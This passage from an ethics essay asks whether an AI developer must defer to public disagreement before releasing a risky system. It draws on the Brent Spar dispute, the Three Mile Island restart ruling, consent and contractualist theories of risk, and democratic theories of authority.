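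On June 16, Greenpeace claimed that the buoy still held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell had said it held only about 100 tonnes of oily sludge, most of it inert silt. Four days later, with the buoy already under tow, Shell gave way. In September, the head of Greenpeace UK admitted in a letter to Shell's UK chairman that the figure was a mistake, The Independent reported. An audit by the Norwegian certification body Det Norske Veritas then found 75–100 tonnes of hydrocarbons, compared with Shell's estimate of 53, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995). Shell's estimate was somewhat low, but Greenpeace's was at least 55 times the amount the audit found.

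The boycott was well under way before Greenpeace published its false number, so the dates don't support the conclusion that the number defeated a sound plan. The error also had no bearing on Greenpeace's two main objections. Someone who thinks that companies should not dump waste at sea will object to dumping even a clean buoy.

Shell's instrumental reasons for heeding the protesters did not depend on whether they were right, because drivers who stayed away cost it the same money whether they objected on principle or believed Greenpeace's estimate of 5,500 tonnes of oil on board. In its *Brent Spar Dossier*, Shell later wrote that it had the support of independent scientists but "did not win public acceptance", and that it needed to change how it operated everywhere.

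Giving way also had drawbacks. The British prime minister, John Major, who had defended the plan, called Shell "wimps" for abandoning it. The retreat did not prevent new restrictions. Nine days later, the countries that jointly protect the north-east Atlantic voted 11 to 2 for a moratorium on sinking oil platforms, and they made the ban permanent in 1998. Other oil companies also lost the option of disposal at sea, although the protesters had boycotted only Shell. Greenpeace's *Brent-Spar-Kampagne* (2015) presents the campaign as an unprecedented success.

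The case also shows that instrumental reasons are hard to forecast, because a plan that no government had opposed led to a diplomatic dispute within months. A developer that sees no protest when it decides can't safely assume that overriding people will have no bad effects.

These reasons depend, uncomfortably, on people's power to harm the company. German drivers influenced Shell because they could buy petrol elsewhere, and the people who fire-bombed service stations also gave it a reason to retreat. A fishing village that would have suffered from a spill but bought no petrol would have given Shell hardly any reason to do so. An instrumentalist who counts everyone's losses would count the damage to the village's catch, but the villagers' disagreement would add nothing unless they could act on it or it distressed them.

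### Fear as a harm: the Three Mile Island restart

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep the undamaged reactor shut until the Commission could determine whether it was safe to operate. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of local residents, tried to make the Commission consider the effects of a restart on residents, arguing that it would cause severe psychological harm and damage the stability and cohesion of nearby communities. The Commission decided not to take evidence on these effects.

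PANE went to court under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to evaluate the environmental effects of their major actions. It won in the U.S. Court of Appeals in 1982 (*People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*), but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983).

All the parties agreed that human health can include psychological health, and the Court did not deny that residents might suffer. It held that the Act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Restarting the reactor would release low-level radiation, create fog and warm the Susquehanna River, and the Commission had considered these effects and the risk of an accident. But the restart would cause distress only through a risk and people's perception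 of that risk, and the Court thought this causal chain too long. It compared the case to a hypothetical one in which strict new rules forced hospitals to close. Patients might die as a result, but the Act would not require anyone to study those deaths, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment.

The decision therefore concerns the scope of one statute, so a developer can't cite it to show that fear doesn't matter. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, wrote separately that the Act can cover psychological injuries, such as those caused by the direct sensory impact of a physical change. The legal commentary *Psychological harm after PANE* argues that the Court's reasoning even supports a general duty on agencies to consider probable psychological effects.

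One of the U.S. Supreme Court's practical worries is more relevant here. The Court found it difficult to distinguish between people made anxious by their strong dislike of a decision, by fear of its effects, or directly by the risk. It thought that agencies would struggle to tell real psychological damage from disagreement with a policy, and that such disagreement belonged in the political process.

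An instrumentalist doesn't need to know what causes the distress, since it is equally bad whatever the cause. On this view, disagreement doesn't count unless it causes distress. A resident who supports the restart but sleeps badly because of it provides a reason against it, while her neighbour, who calmly thinks that nobody should impose such a risk on the town, provides none. A regulator could also reduce the distress without addressing the disagreement, by offering counselling or making sure that fewer people heard about the restart.

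### The Health and Safety Executive's "societal concerns"

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, counts public concern more broadly. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) distinguishes individual concerns, about how a hazard affects a person and the things she values, from societal concerns. Societal concerns involve hazards that could have "adverse repercussions for the institutions responsible" for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. HSE's examples include nuclear power, rail travel and genetically modified organisms. These hazards often threaten many people at once or expose vulnerable groups such as children, and their risks and benefits tend to fall on different people.

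Defined this way, public concern appears to count as an effect. HSE worries that people would lose trust in the company, the regulator and the government after a disaster, even if the precautions had been very good. It therefore considers both individual risk and societal concern when it decides whether an activity is tolerable.

Some of HSE's decisions are difficult to explain this way. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, England. HSE's parent commission consulted the public on licensing companies that run such activities. The historical risk of death was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. The people consulted still wanted licensing, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE suggested that they wanted it because they believed organisations that help young people by challenging them owe a very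 high standard of care.

Domestic gas, a similar case, killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, a lower risk than the one in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. But some of the deaths happened because landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, and the victims were often young tenants. HSE wrote that such concerns in effect override the average figures, and it responded with firm enforcement and publicity.

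HSE may have been protecting public confidence in both cases, as an instrumentalist could argue. But HSE also holds that a successful decision is one that most accurately reflects society's ethical and value preferences, and a regulator could protect its reputation without reflecting anyone's preferences if nobody noticed. HSE therefore seems to treat public concern as more than an effect, although its definition mentions only effects.

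HSE doesn't explain why it owes it to the public to reflect their values. Perhaps doing so is part of a public regulator's job, in which case a private developer has no such duty. HSE also doesn't defer to every public alarm. It warns against "regulating slavishly" in response to attitudes that may soon pass, and it left Parliament to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justify the risks.

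The concept is also vague. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a research report, calls it important but "arguably somewhat elusive and nebulous". Another, *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, points out that different groups' concerns commonly conflict. HSE's current web page adds to the ambiguity by describing the aim as a decision-making process that is "perceived as valid", which a process can achieve either by being valid or by looking valid.

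### The secrecy objection

If only effects matter, anything that prevents the effects removes the reason. Suppose that the developer in the invented case would lose $100 million worth of benefits, to itself and others, by waiting as the majority wants. If it releases the system openly, there is a 30% chance of a boycott that does $200 million of harm and a 10% chance of a restrictive law that does $800 million. The expected harm is then

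0.3 × $200 million + 0.1 × $800 million = $140 million.

That is more than the cost of waiting, so the developer should wait. But suppose a $20 million publicity campaign would halve both chances by convincing people that protest is pointless. The total cost of releasing falls to $90 million, so the developer should run the campaign and go ahead. It might do even better by hiding the release. If the chance of discovery is 5% and discovery would do $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is only $50 million.

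The public's estimates, limits and wishes are the same in all three cases, but the instrumental reason to wait outweighs the drawbacks of waiting only in the first. If only effects count, deferring to people, discouraging them and deceiving them are just ways to avoid trouble, and the developer should choose whichever has the smallest drawbacks.

Persuasion isn't always suspect. If the developer gives people accurate information and they change their minds, they no longer disagree, so even someone who thinks disagreement counts in itself has none left to consider. But an instrumentalist who looks only at the resulting protest must treat accurate information the same as an equally successful misleading campaign.

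The method of isolation tests the objection in an extreme case by holding effects and evidence fixed and varying only the disagreement. Suppose the 0.1% estimate is correct, the developer releases the system secretly, nobody ever learns of it, and no catastrophe occurs. Many people would still think the developer wronged the majority who wanted it to wait, but they may be reacting to the secrecy rather than the override. If an equally secret release seems just as bad when the public would have been content with it, the secrecy explains the whole reaction.

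A cleaner case leaves out the secrecy. Suppose everyone knows about the release, but the objectors are so used to companies ignoring them that they feel no distress, lose no trust and do nothing. Anyone who still thinks their objection gives the developer a reason to wait must think it counts in itself, not only through its effects.

### The policy-level reply

The instrumentalist's best reply is that developers should choose general policies instead of calculating the effects of each release separately. Over time, a policy of openness and deference to the people at risk may have better results than managing their opinion case by case. Instrumental theories of democracy defend majority rule in a similar way.

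The reply is strong, because a developer that hid one release would probably hide others. If it hid twenty, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one would come out is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The first discovery would also make people doubt everything the developer had told them about its other releases. If that raised the harm from $1 billion to $4 billion, the expected harm would be about $2.6 billion, compared with $2 billion for waiting all twenty times. Hiding all twenty would therefore be worse than waiting, even though each secret release looked better than waiting when considered alone.

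There are further arguments for the policy. A developer with money at stake is a poor judge of whether it will be caught. Staff who learn to hide harmless releases will know how to hide harmful ones. People also have little reason to trust a company that is open only when it has not much to lose. After Brent Spar, Shell decided to change its approach everywhere, not just to the disposal of old buoys. The British government likewise adopted openness and wide involvement as standing principles in 2003, according to its *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*.

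This may be enough for real developers. No developer can be certain that a secret will stay hidden or that an override will do no harm, so an instrumentalist can consistently tell all of them to be open and to defer. But the policy's advantages depend on the facts. If campaigners regularly stirred up opposition with claims as inaccurate as the 5,500-tonne figure, deference might do more harm than good, and the instrumentalist would have to abandon the policy.

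The reply is less convincing about an override that is known to be harmless. Suppose a developer is making its last release before it closes down. Its staff are retiring, and nobody else will ever find out about the override, so no other company can follow its example. Keeping to the policy would protect nothing. If the developer still has a reason to keep to it, that reason doesn't come from the effects of this decision. If it has no such reason, the override isn't wrong, and the policy doesn't explain why it seemed wrong.

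An instrumentalist may still criticise the developer's character, because a company willing to override the majority would be dangerous in other circumstances. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't give the company a reason to wait this time. It also misstates the majority's complaint, which would be about what the developer did to them rather than what similar conduct might do to other people on other occasions.

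The instrumentalist can instead accept that the harmless override is not wrong and explain away the feeling that it is. People learned their moral reactions in a world where secrets leak and confident companies make mistakes, so those reactions may be unreliable in a case where neither can happen. This position is consistent, and no thought experiment can refute it. But it no longer explains what seemed wrong with the override, so anyone who still thinks the majority had a legitimate complaint will need to base it on something other than the override's effects.

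### What officials want from participation

The policy-level reply also assumes that people who value openness only for its results will stick to it. Some evidence comes from *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, for which Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed 43 professionals in 11 European countries who had been involved in participation exercises on water or wildlife policy. They classified the interviewees' reasons for participation under Fiorino's substantive, normative and instrumental headings, and added a "legalistic" heading for participation that organisers arrange only because the rules require it.

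| Rationale | All respondents | Government officials |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 40 | 19 |
| Legalistic | 7 | 4 |
| Substantive | 3 | 3 |
| Normative | 2 | 1 |

Some people gave more than one kind of reason, so the totals exceed the number of interviews. The sample was not representative, and about half of the instrumental answers came from Germany. But Wesselink and colleagues describe earlier British studies with similar results, including a survey of English highway authorities in which normative reasons were mostly absent. Campaign groups were no more idealistic than officials, since all 12 reasons their employees gave were instrumental. One respondent explained that such groups don't promote participation on issues where they already have influence, because it would let their opponents in.

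These motives affect who gets a hearing and what participants can change. Wesselink and colleagues argue that an organiser with normative motives would include everyone with a stake, at every stage. An organiser with instrumental motives would invite people who can block the plan or whose help it needs, and would discuss the plan's details but not its goal. One German consultant said that officials take campaign groups seriously when they can credibly threaten legal action. If the organiser's motives are legalistic, the exercise is likely to be a formality.

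The interviews don't show that instrumental motives produced worse decisions, and individual officials may not be to blame for having those motives. European law had usually fixed the objectives before the public had any say, and official guidance on the main water directive stated that participation was not an objective in itself. Officials carrying out the directive therefore had good reason to treat participation as a means of doing so.

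Still, the pattern is awkward for the policy-level reply. A general policy of deference would have to give weight to people who cannot cause trouble, and an organiser with instrumental motives has least reason to invite them. A developer that consulted the public for instrumental reasons would hear from large customers, legislators and groups with lawyers, and could easily miss most of the people exposed to the risk.

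## Whether people exposed to a risk have a claim to be asked

Someone who has no lawyer, lives in another country and buys nothing from the developer can cause it very little trouble. If she has a claim to be asked, it must rest on something other than how she might react. The most direct basis is consent, on which the developer needs her permission because she would bear the danger.

### The argument from consent

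The argument has four steps:

1. Each person has a claim that others not harm her.
2. She also has a claim that others not expose her to a serious risk of harm, even if no harm follows.
3. Only she can waive that claim.
4. A developer that exposes her without her agreement therefore infringes her claim, unless the case falls under some exception.

Few people dispute the first step. The second is less obvious, because someone who escapes harm seems to have lost nothing. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the gun does not fire, and the stranger never finds out. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed "pure" risks of this kind in *Imposing Risks* (1986). Smith points out that in Thomson's case the potential victim or a bystander could have used force to prevent the act, and that punishing the person responsible would be legitimate. If the man did no harm, it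 is hard to say what right he infringed, unless people have a right not to be exposed to the risk.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends such a right because of how much it explains. It accounts for why nobody may play Russian roulette on other people or expose them to high levels of radiation for no particular reason, and it connects these judgements to familiar ones about self-defence, punishment and compensation.

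Under the third step, other people cannot give permission on her behalf, just as the rest of my street cannot vote to lend me my neighbour's car. If 60% of the people at risk agreed to a release, the other 40% would still have their claims.

MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, thought that the consent of the people affected was the most promising way to justify centralised decisions that impose risks. He doubted that asking how safe is safe enough in terms of justice, rights or efficiency would make much progress. But he held that nobody can obtain actual consent for a decision that affects large numbers of people.

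Public disagreement has a limited role in this argument. A claim stands until its holder waives it, so people who have never heard of the release have the same claim as people who object to it. The developer can't presume that people who object would have agreed, but their objection doesn't create the claim.

### The paralysis objection

Robert Nozick raised the main difficulty in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If harming someone violates her rights, he asked, how small a chance of the same harm also violates them? A rule that counts every chance as a violation forbids almost everything people do. In Hansson's (2004) examples from *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, I increase your risk of death by driving in your town, and you increase mine by heating your house with coal. If everyone exposed to a risk can veto it, we can all stop one another from doing such things.

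Unanimous agreement quickly becomes unlikely as numbers grow. Suppose each person affected by a project independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that 1,000 people all agree is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. For 10,000 people it is about one in 22,000. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, adds that if unanimity were required, a few people who refused could keep out industries that everyone needs. Often every option carries some risk, so vetoes might rule out all of them.

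Philosophers call this objection the problem of paralysis. It shows that people may impose some risks without consent, but not which ones. Driving is permissible, but nobody thinks a driver may therefore take a one-in-ten chance of running someone over. So a developer that appeals to the objection still has to explain why the risk from its release is like the risk from ordinary driving. Each of the usual replies to the objection can be read as an account of which risks don't require consent.

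### A minimum level of risk

The simplest reply is that a person's claim covers only risks above some minimum probability. Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could supply this minimum. In the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. There is therefore no minimum size for harms that are certain, and he saw no basis in that tradition for a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a large harm need not be treated like a slight harm, but he thinks any minimum would have to come from outside the theory of rights. *Risk Ethics* also describes it as implausible to set the minimum without considering benefits.

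*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

The developer in the invented case would probably fail the test under any reasonable minimum. If the catastrophe would kill everyone exposed, each of them faces a 0.1% chance of death by the developer's own estimate. That is a thousand times the annual risk of one in a million that Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats as broadly acceptable. A minimum high enough to exempt the release would also let a factory expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of dying from a leak without infringing anybody's claim, even though the expected number of deaths would be ten.

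McCarthy avoids a fixed minimum by denying that rights are absolute. He considers a person who suddenly needs a small amount of an absent neighbour's medicine to stay alive. She may take it, but not if she only wanted it for a little pleasure, or if the neighbour needed it to survive. Following Thomson, he concludes that one may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. A pleasant Sunday drive that gives a man by the road a one-in-a-million chance of death needs very little good to justify it, and speeding needs more. Some risks are so grave that normally no benefit would justify them.

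A game of Russian roulette with one bullet in a million chambers is an apparent counterexample. It exposes the man to the same risk as the drive and might give the same pleasure, but many people would find it impermissible. McCarthy suggests that the difference is in the agent's intentions, which his theory could take into account. A developer that doesn't want a catastrophe is more like the driver in this respect, though it imposes as much risk as a thousand such drives.

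On this account, if the public refuses the release, the developer must show that the benefits sufficiently outweigh the burden on each person, which it wouldn't need to show to people who had agreed. The refusal can therefore be outweighed, which the earlier definition of a reason in itself allows.

### Compensation

Nozick also considered permitting risky acts if whoever performs them compensates other people. The person who took the medicine ought to replace it, and a driver's insurance pays the people he injures. Compensation makes it easier to justify an activity to those who lose by it.

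A developer can meet this condition for ordinary accidents but not for the worst ones. If the catastrophe killed everyone it reached, nobody would be left to receive the money, and the developer might not survive to pay it. The developer would therefore have to pay people in advance for being exposed to the risk. Suppose a fair price for accepting a one-in-a-million chance of death is $5. At the same rate, a 0.1% chance costs $5,000 a person, or $1.5 trillion for 300 million people. The rate would probably rise with the risk, since many people who would accept $5 for a one-in-a-million chance of death would refuse $5,000 for a 0.1% chance.

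Paying people for bearing a risk is also different from asking whether they accept it. A developer that sets the payment itself treats every refusal as a request for more money, but someone who would accept at most a 0.01% chance of catastrophe may not accept a higher risk for any amount.

### Hypothetical consent

If nobody can obtain everyone's actual consent, it may be enough that reasonable people would consent. MacLean explored this approach and described three models of consent, each of which could justify more than the last but was also more controversial.

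Hansson objects that reasonable people might not agree on how to treat risk. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles for society without knowing what position they would occupy. Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome was least bad, and Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average expected welfare. Rawls's rule, applied directly to the release, would reject it however small the chance of catastrophe, while Harsanyi's would accept it if the expected benefits were large enough. A developer could therefore get either answer by choosing which rule the imagined people follow. If they all follow the same rule, their consent adds nothing, because the rule already determines the answer.

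Another problem is that people who would have agreed have not actually agreed. If a woman refuses, the developer cannot claim to have her permission because a reasonable version of her would have agreed. It can argue that its reasons ought to persuade her, but then it is relying on those reasons rather than on her consent.

### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when other considerations override it. He reaches his answer through five successive rules.

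The first allows exposure whenever a benefit to anyone outweighs the risk, which would let a company endanger one person for another's profit. The second requires that the benefit to the exposed person herself outweigh the risk. This would ban most traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' journeys. The third also allows exposure within a shared system in which several people are exposed to the same risk and she benefits overall, so others may endanger her by driving if she may do the same to them.

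The fourth rule lets people exchange different risks. Suppose you live near a factory whose product you don't use, and someone in another town uses it but lives near a factory that makes something you do use. Each of you bears a risk for the other. The rule permits any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage, including one in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires the system to give the exposed person a fair share of its advantages.

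This is the most promising reply, since it permits driving and most industry without letting one person's gain cancel another's loss. A developer can appeal to it by saying that people already live with many technologies that endanger them slightly and benefit them greatly, and that AI is another.

However, Hansson's rule requires the release to benefit each exposed person, so the developer cannot settle the matter by pointing to the average benefit. Suppose treatments resulting from the release would reduce a woman's chance of dying from disease by 0.3 percentage points. She gains if the chance of a fatal catastrophe is 0.1%, as the developer thinks, but loses if it is 1%, as the outside experts think. If she can't afford the treatments, she loses on either estimate.

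The fairness condition is even harder to meet. A catastrophe would kill shareholders and villagers alike, but the profits would go mainly to the shareholders. The developer could spread the benefits more fairly by sharing its revenue or giving poorer countries free access, so the condition is not impossible to meet. It is much less clear that a system which compensates people over a lifetime for many small risks can include one that might kill them all, because people who lose in one exchange can only make up the loss if there are later exchanges. Hansson makes the related point that good and bad luck even out over many road accidents but cannot do so over a nuclear war.

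His criterion also shifts the burden of proof. Standard risk analysis assesses whether a risk is worth taking overall, whereas his requires a justification for exposing each person to it. As stated, though, it doesn't require anyone to ask that person, and it permits exposing someone who objects if the system is fair and benefits her.

### Contractualism before and after the outcome

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out the best-known version of contractualism about right and wrong. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, whether an action is right on this view depends on whether we could justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare individual people's objections to it with individual objections to the alternatives, and many small objections don't add up to a large one.

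When an action is risky, we have to decide whether to compare people's claims before or after we know who is harmed. Suppose a million people will each suffer a painful month-long illness unless all of them are vaccinated, and the vaccine gives each person an independent one-in-100,000 chance of death.

- Before the outcome (*ex ante*), everyone has the same prospects. Each exchanges a certain month of illness for a tiny chance of death, and if that is a good exchange, nobody has a strong objection.
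- After the outcome (*ex post*), about ten people have died. Each of them has lost her life, and everybody else has avoided only a month of illness. Since the months do not add up, the strongest objection comes from the dead, and the vaccination seems wrong.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualism. If outcomes count, the risks that most public policy creates become difficult to justify. If only prospects count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

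The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by prospects in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), which, according to its subtitle, offers a way to count the numbers without aggregating. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) maintains that judging by outcomes is still viable, but must address the problem that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that judging by prospects cannot explain why the eventual victims of a risky practice should receive compensation. If the vaccination was fully justified to the ten people beforehand, it is hard to say what anyone owes their families.

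Prospects also depend on what people know. In the vaccine case, suppose a test reveals the names of the ten people who would die. The number of deaths would be the same, but those ten people would now have a decisive objection that nobody had before the test. Suikkanen regards it as a defect that objections depend on whether the victims' identities are known, and proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under.

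The invented release differs from the vaccine because its risk is shared. If a million people face a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, a hundred times as many as from the vaccine. But there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies, in which case nobody has a victim's objection. Someone who judges by outcomes and discounts each objection by the chance that anyone will have it could therefore treat the release more leniently than the vaccine. Someone who judges by outcomes without discounting will prohibit any act that might kill somebody, which brings back paralysis. Judging by prospects avoids both results, because the release exposes each person to a hundred times the vaccine's risk of death.

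That doesn't make it the better view in every case. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a factory. A repairman can stop it but would have a 90% chance of dying, or the factory can vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Venting causes ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, but judging by prospects would still favour it, since the repairman faces far more danger than any single neighbour. Hansson thinks a rational person could decide to spare the repairman. Others will find it incredible that we ought to accept about nine more expected deaths to protect him.

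### Refusing and having reason to refuse

Contractualism and the argument from consent both take each person seriously, but they treat her actual answer to whether she accepts the risk differently. This difference matters most in the isolated version of the invented case, where neither effects nor evidence about the danger can explain why a refusal should count.

If actual consent matters, the majority's refusal gives the developer a reason to wait that it would not have if everyone had agreed. If the release need only be justifiable to each person, the refusal does not in itself change whether the release is justified, because the burdens and benefits are the same either way. The refusal might still be evidence about the majority's interests, for instance by showing that people expect to be denied the benefits. That evidence would concern how the release would affect people's lives, not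 the probability of a catastrophe. Once the developer had taken those interests fully into account, the refusal would give it no further reason to wait.

One proposal from a research project at Stockholm University makes the strength of a person's right against risk depend on her attitude to risk, so the public's strict limit of 0.01% would give people a stronger claim. The proposal uses her attitude as a proxy for how much she values what the right protects, so the attitude is again evidence, this time about her values.

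Medicine provides the best argument that refusal counts in itself. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation is plainly in the patient's interest and the surgeon could justify it to her. But the patient's refusal mainly affects the patient. Someone who objects to an AI release can avoid all risk from it only by stopping it for everyone, including people who want it. The medical case therefore supports giving the objector's refusal some weight, but not letting her veto the release.

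Contractualists can also accept a claim to be asked. Scanlon holds that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. A principle that let companies risk people's lives without asking would deprive them of that control, so they might reasonably reject it. The developer would then have to consult them and give their answer some weight. How much weight would depend on which other principles people could reasonably reject. For example, a patient who needs the new system to survive could reasonably reject a principle that let any one stranger block it.

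### Asking everyone on the planet

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies these questions to AI developers. He imagines a taxi driver who suggests jumping an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two members of the passenger's family and the driver. The passenger declines. Häggström compares this with the decision OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, faced over whether to release GPT-5, then unreleased. He thinks Altman had an even stronger obligation to show restraint than the driver, partly because the driver at least asked his passengers.

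The comparison makes individual consent look easier than it is. A taxi holds a few people, who can discuss the jump and wait for the bridge to close if one of them refuses. Häggström recognises that this doesn't work for eight billion people. Drawing on an earlier article by Hansson, he argues that a veto for everyone would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. But anything less would leave individuals without a right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call such an arrangement informed consent.

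Häggström nevertheless holds that developers need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters who understand it. In August 2025 he saw neither. He argues that even if the companies' plans succeed, they are likely to upend the labour market and transform the whole of society. This reason doesn't depend on any estimate of catastrophe, so a developer would need consent even if it proved its system safe.

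However, the argument changes when consent is collective rather than individual. Someone who votes against the release and loses hasn't waived her claim. If the vote permits the developer to expose her to the risk anyway, that must be because a majority has authority over her, which the four-step argument doesn't establish.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, raises the same difficulty. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, considers proposals such as injecting sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Under the Oxford Principles, an influential set of guidelines, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. Wong thinks this is practically impossible for everyone a deployment would affect. Future generations cannot consent. People alive today would be consenting to something whose consequences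 even scientists don't understand well, and their agreement may not be voluntary because nobody could opt out.

Wong compares this explicit consent with implied consent, which is inferred from what people do, and with hypothetical consent. He argues that the choice among them depends on a person's ideal of politics. Believers in participatory democracy tend to demand explicit consent, while supporters of representative democracy may be satisfied if people would consent to the institutions that decide. Calling a project undemocratic merely because nobody asked each person directly therefore assumes the participatory ideal, which is contested.

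This is a fair warning to critics of AI developers, but it helps the developers less than it may seem to. In a representative democracy, voters can remove the officials who make such decisions. A company that decides without a legislature's approval can't claim those officials' legitimacy.

### Whether using a product amounts to consent

A developer with hundreds of millions of customers may reply that those customers have already consented by using its products. Chauncey Starr relied on a similar idea when he tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records. Wong points out that this approach assumes people's values stay the same over time and carry over from markets to other kinds of decision. He also thinks it gives power to experts, who can claim to infer other people's consent without asking them.

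The developer's version has a more specific flaw, which is that using a product can show that someone accepts a risk only if she could have avoided it by not using the product. A climber who buys a rope accepts the chance that it will break, because she could have stayed on the ground. But people who refuse to use an AI system are as exposed to a global catastrophe it might cause as people who use it. Since the danger is the same either way, a person may as well take the benefits, and doing so doesn't show whether she accepts the danger.

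Using the system also comes too late to count as permission, because the developer needs permission before releasing it. A customer's use of an earlier model does not show that she accepts a more dangerous successor.

A customer who agrees to the risk can waive only her own claim. Suppose 60% of the people at risk use the product and have read and signed an honest statement of the 0.1% estimate. Their consent would be real and would make the release easier to justify to them, but the other 40% would not have consented. If the 60% had only clicked "accept" on terms that don't mention the catastrophe, they would not have consented either, because people cannot consent to a danger nobody has told them about.

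A customer's use of a product can show that she finds it valuable, which bears on whether Hansson's system works to her advantage. It can also amount to consent to risks that fall only on her, such as the risk of following poor advice from a product that warned her about its errors.

### When the public accepts more risk than the developer

In the reverse of the invented case, the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, twice its limit of 0.5%. The public knows this and would accept up to 5%. Everyone who would be exposed gives valid consent and asks the developer to go ahead.

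Consent from the people exposed to a risk removes an objection to releasing the system, but it doesn't oblige the developer to release it. A surgeon may refuse to perform an operation she considers too dangerous, even if the patient wants it and understands the odds. The developer may likewise keep to its own limit, unless it has promised to release the system or has some other duty to provide it. People who would die without the system may have a claim to help, but that claim comes from their need and would exist even if they had never said they accept the risk.

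The developer may even be required to wait. Wong notes that consent is not always enough to justify a decision, citing Stephen Gardiner's example of slavery, which consent cannot normally justify. A catastrophe would also affect people who cannot give valid consent, such as young children and, if it lasted long enough, people born after it began.

Therefore, only the argument from consent lets the public stop a developer that wants to proceed without letting it compel one that wants to hold back. The instrumental view treats refusal and agreement almost alike, since a disappointed public can punish a developer for waiting just as an angry one can punish it for going ahead. Public opinion can also be evidence for either course, because informed people who are calm about a danger may know something the developer does not.

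## Whether a majority has authority over a private developer

A vote can permit what some of the voters refuse, so it cannot rest on each person's consent. It needs authority, which is a right to decide that gives others a reason to comply whether or not the decision is good. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low still has a reason to obey it if whoever set it had the right to do so. Similarly, if the majority in the invented case has authority over the developer, the developer has a reason to wait even if waiting is a mistake.

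### Why an equal say might matter apart from results

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says people are in "the circumstances of politics" when they need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. He thinks majority voting is a respectful way to decide. It gives each person's opinion the most weight it can have while everyone's counts equally, and the winners need not claim that the losers were stupid or selfish. The invented release fits his description because it exposes everyone or no one, and people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% still disagree about whether that is too high. On Waldron's view, a developer that overrides the majority treats its own opinion as enough to settle a shared question.

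In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, so anyone who imposes their own idea of fair treatment will probably favour themselves without noticing. He concludes that we must treat people as equals in a way they can see, and that an equal vote does this. A developer that overrides the public openly ranks its own judgement above that of the people who might die. It may sincerely say that it gave their lives full weight, but they cannot check this, and they know that it stands to profit.

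Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), traces the value of democracy to a claim not to be subordinate to another person, as a servant is to a master. A landlord who can ruin a farmer at any time is the farmer's superior, whereas a drought that ruins him makes nobody his superior. When everyone has an equal opportunity to influence a decision, no individual stands above the rest. On this account, the developer wrongs people by putting a few executives above everyone else in deciding how much danger everyone will live with. A fair lottery between release and delay would avoid that wrong, so Kolodny's complaint is not that the majority failed to get its way.

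### Domination through risk

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another when he can interfere with her choices and she has no control over whether he does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is still unfree because the master could.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) apply this theory to risk. One example is from Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the tyres of experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them in 2018. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." No car injured anyone in the family, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company testing the cars wronged them because their safety depended on its will.

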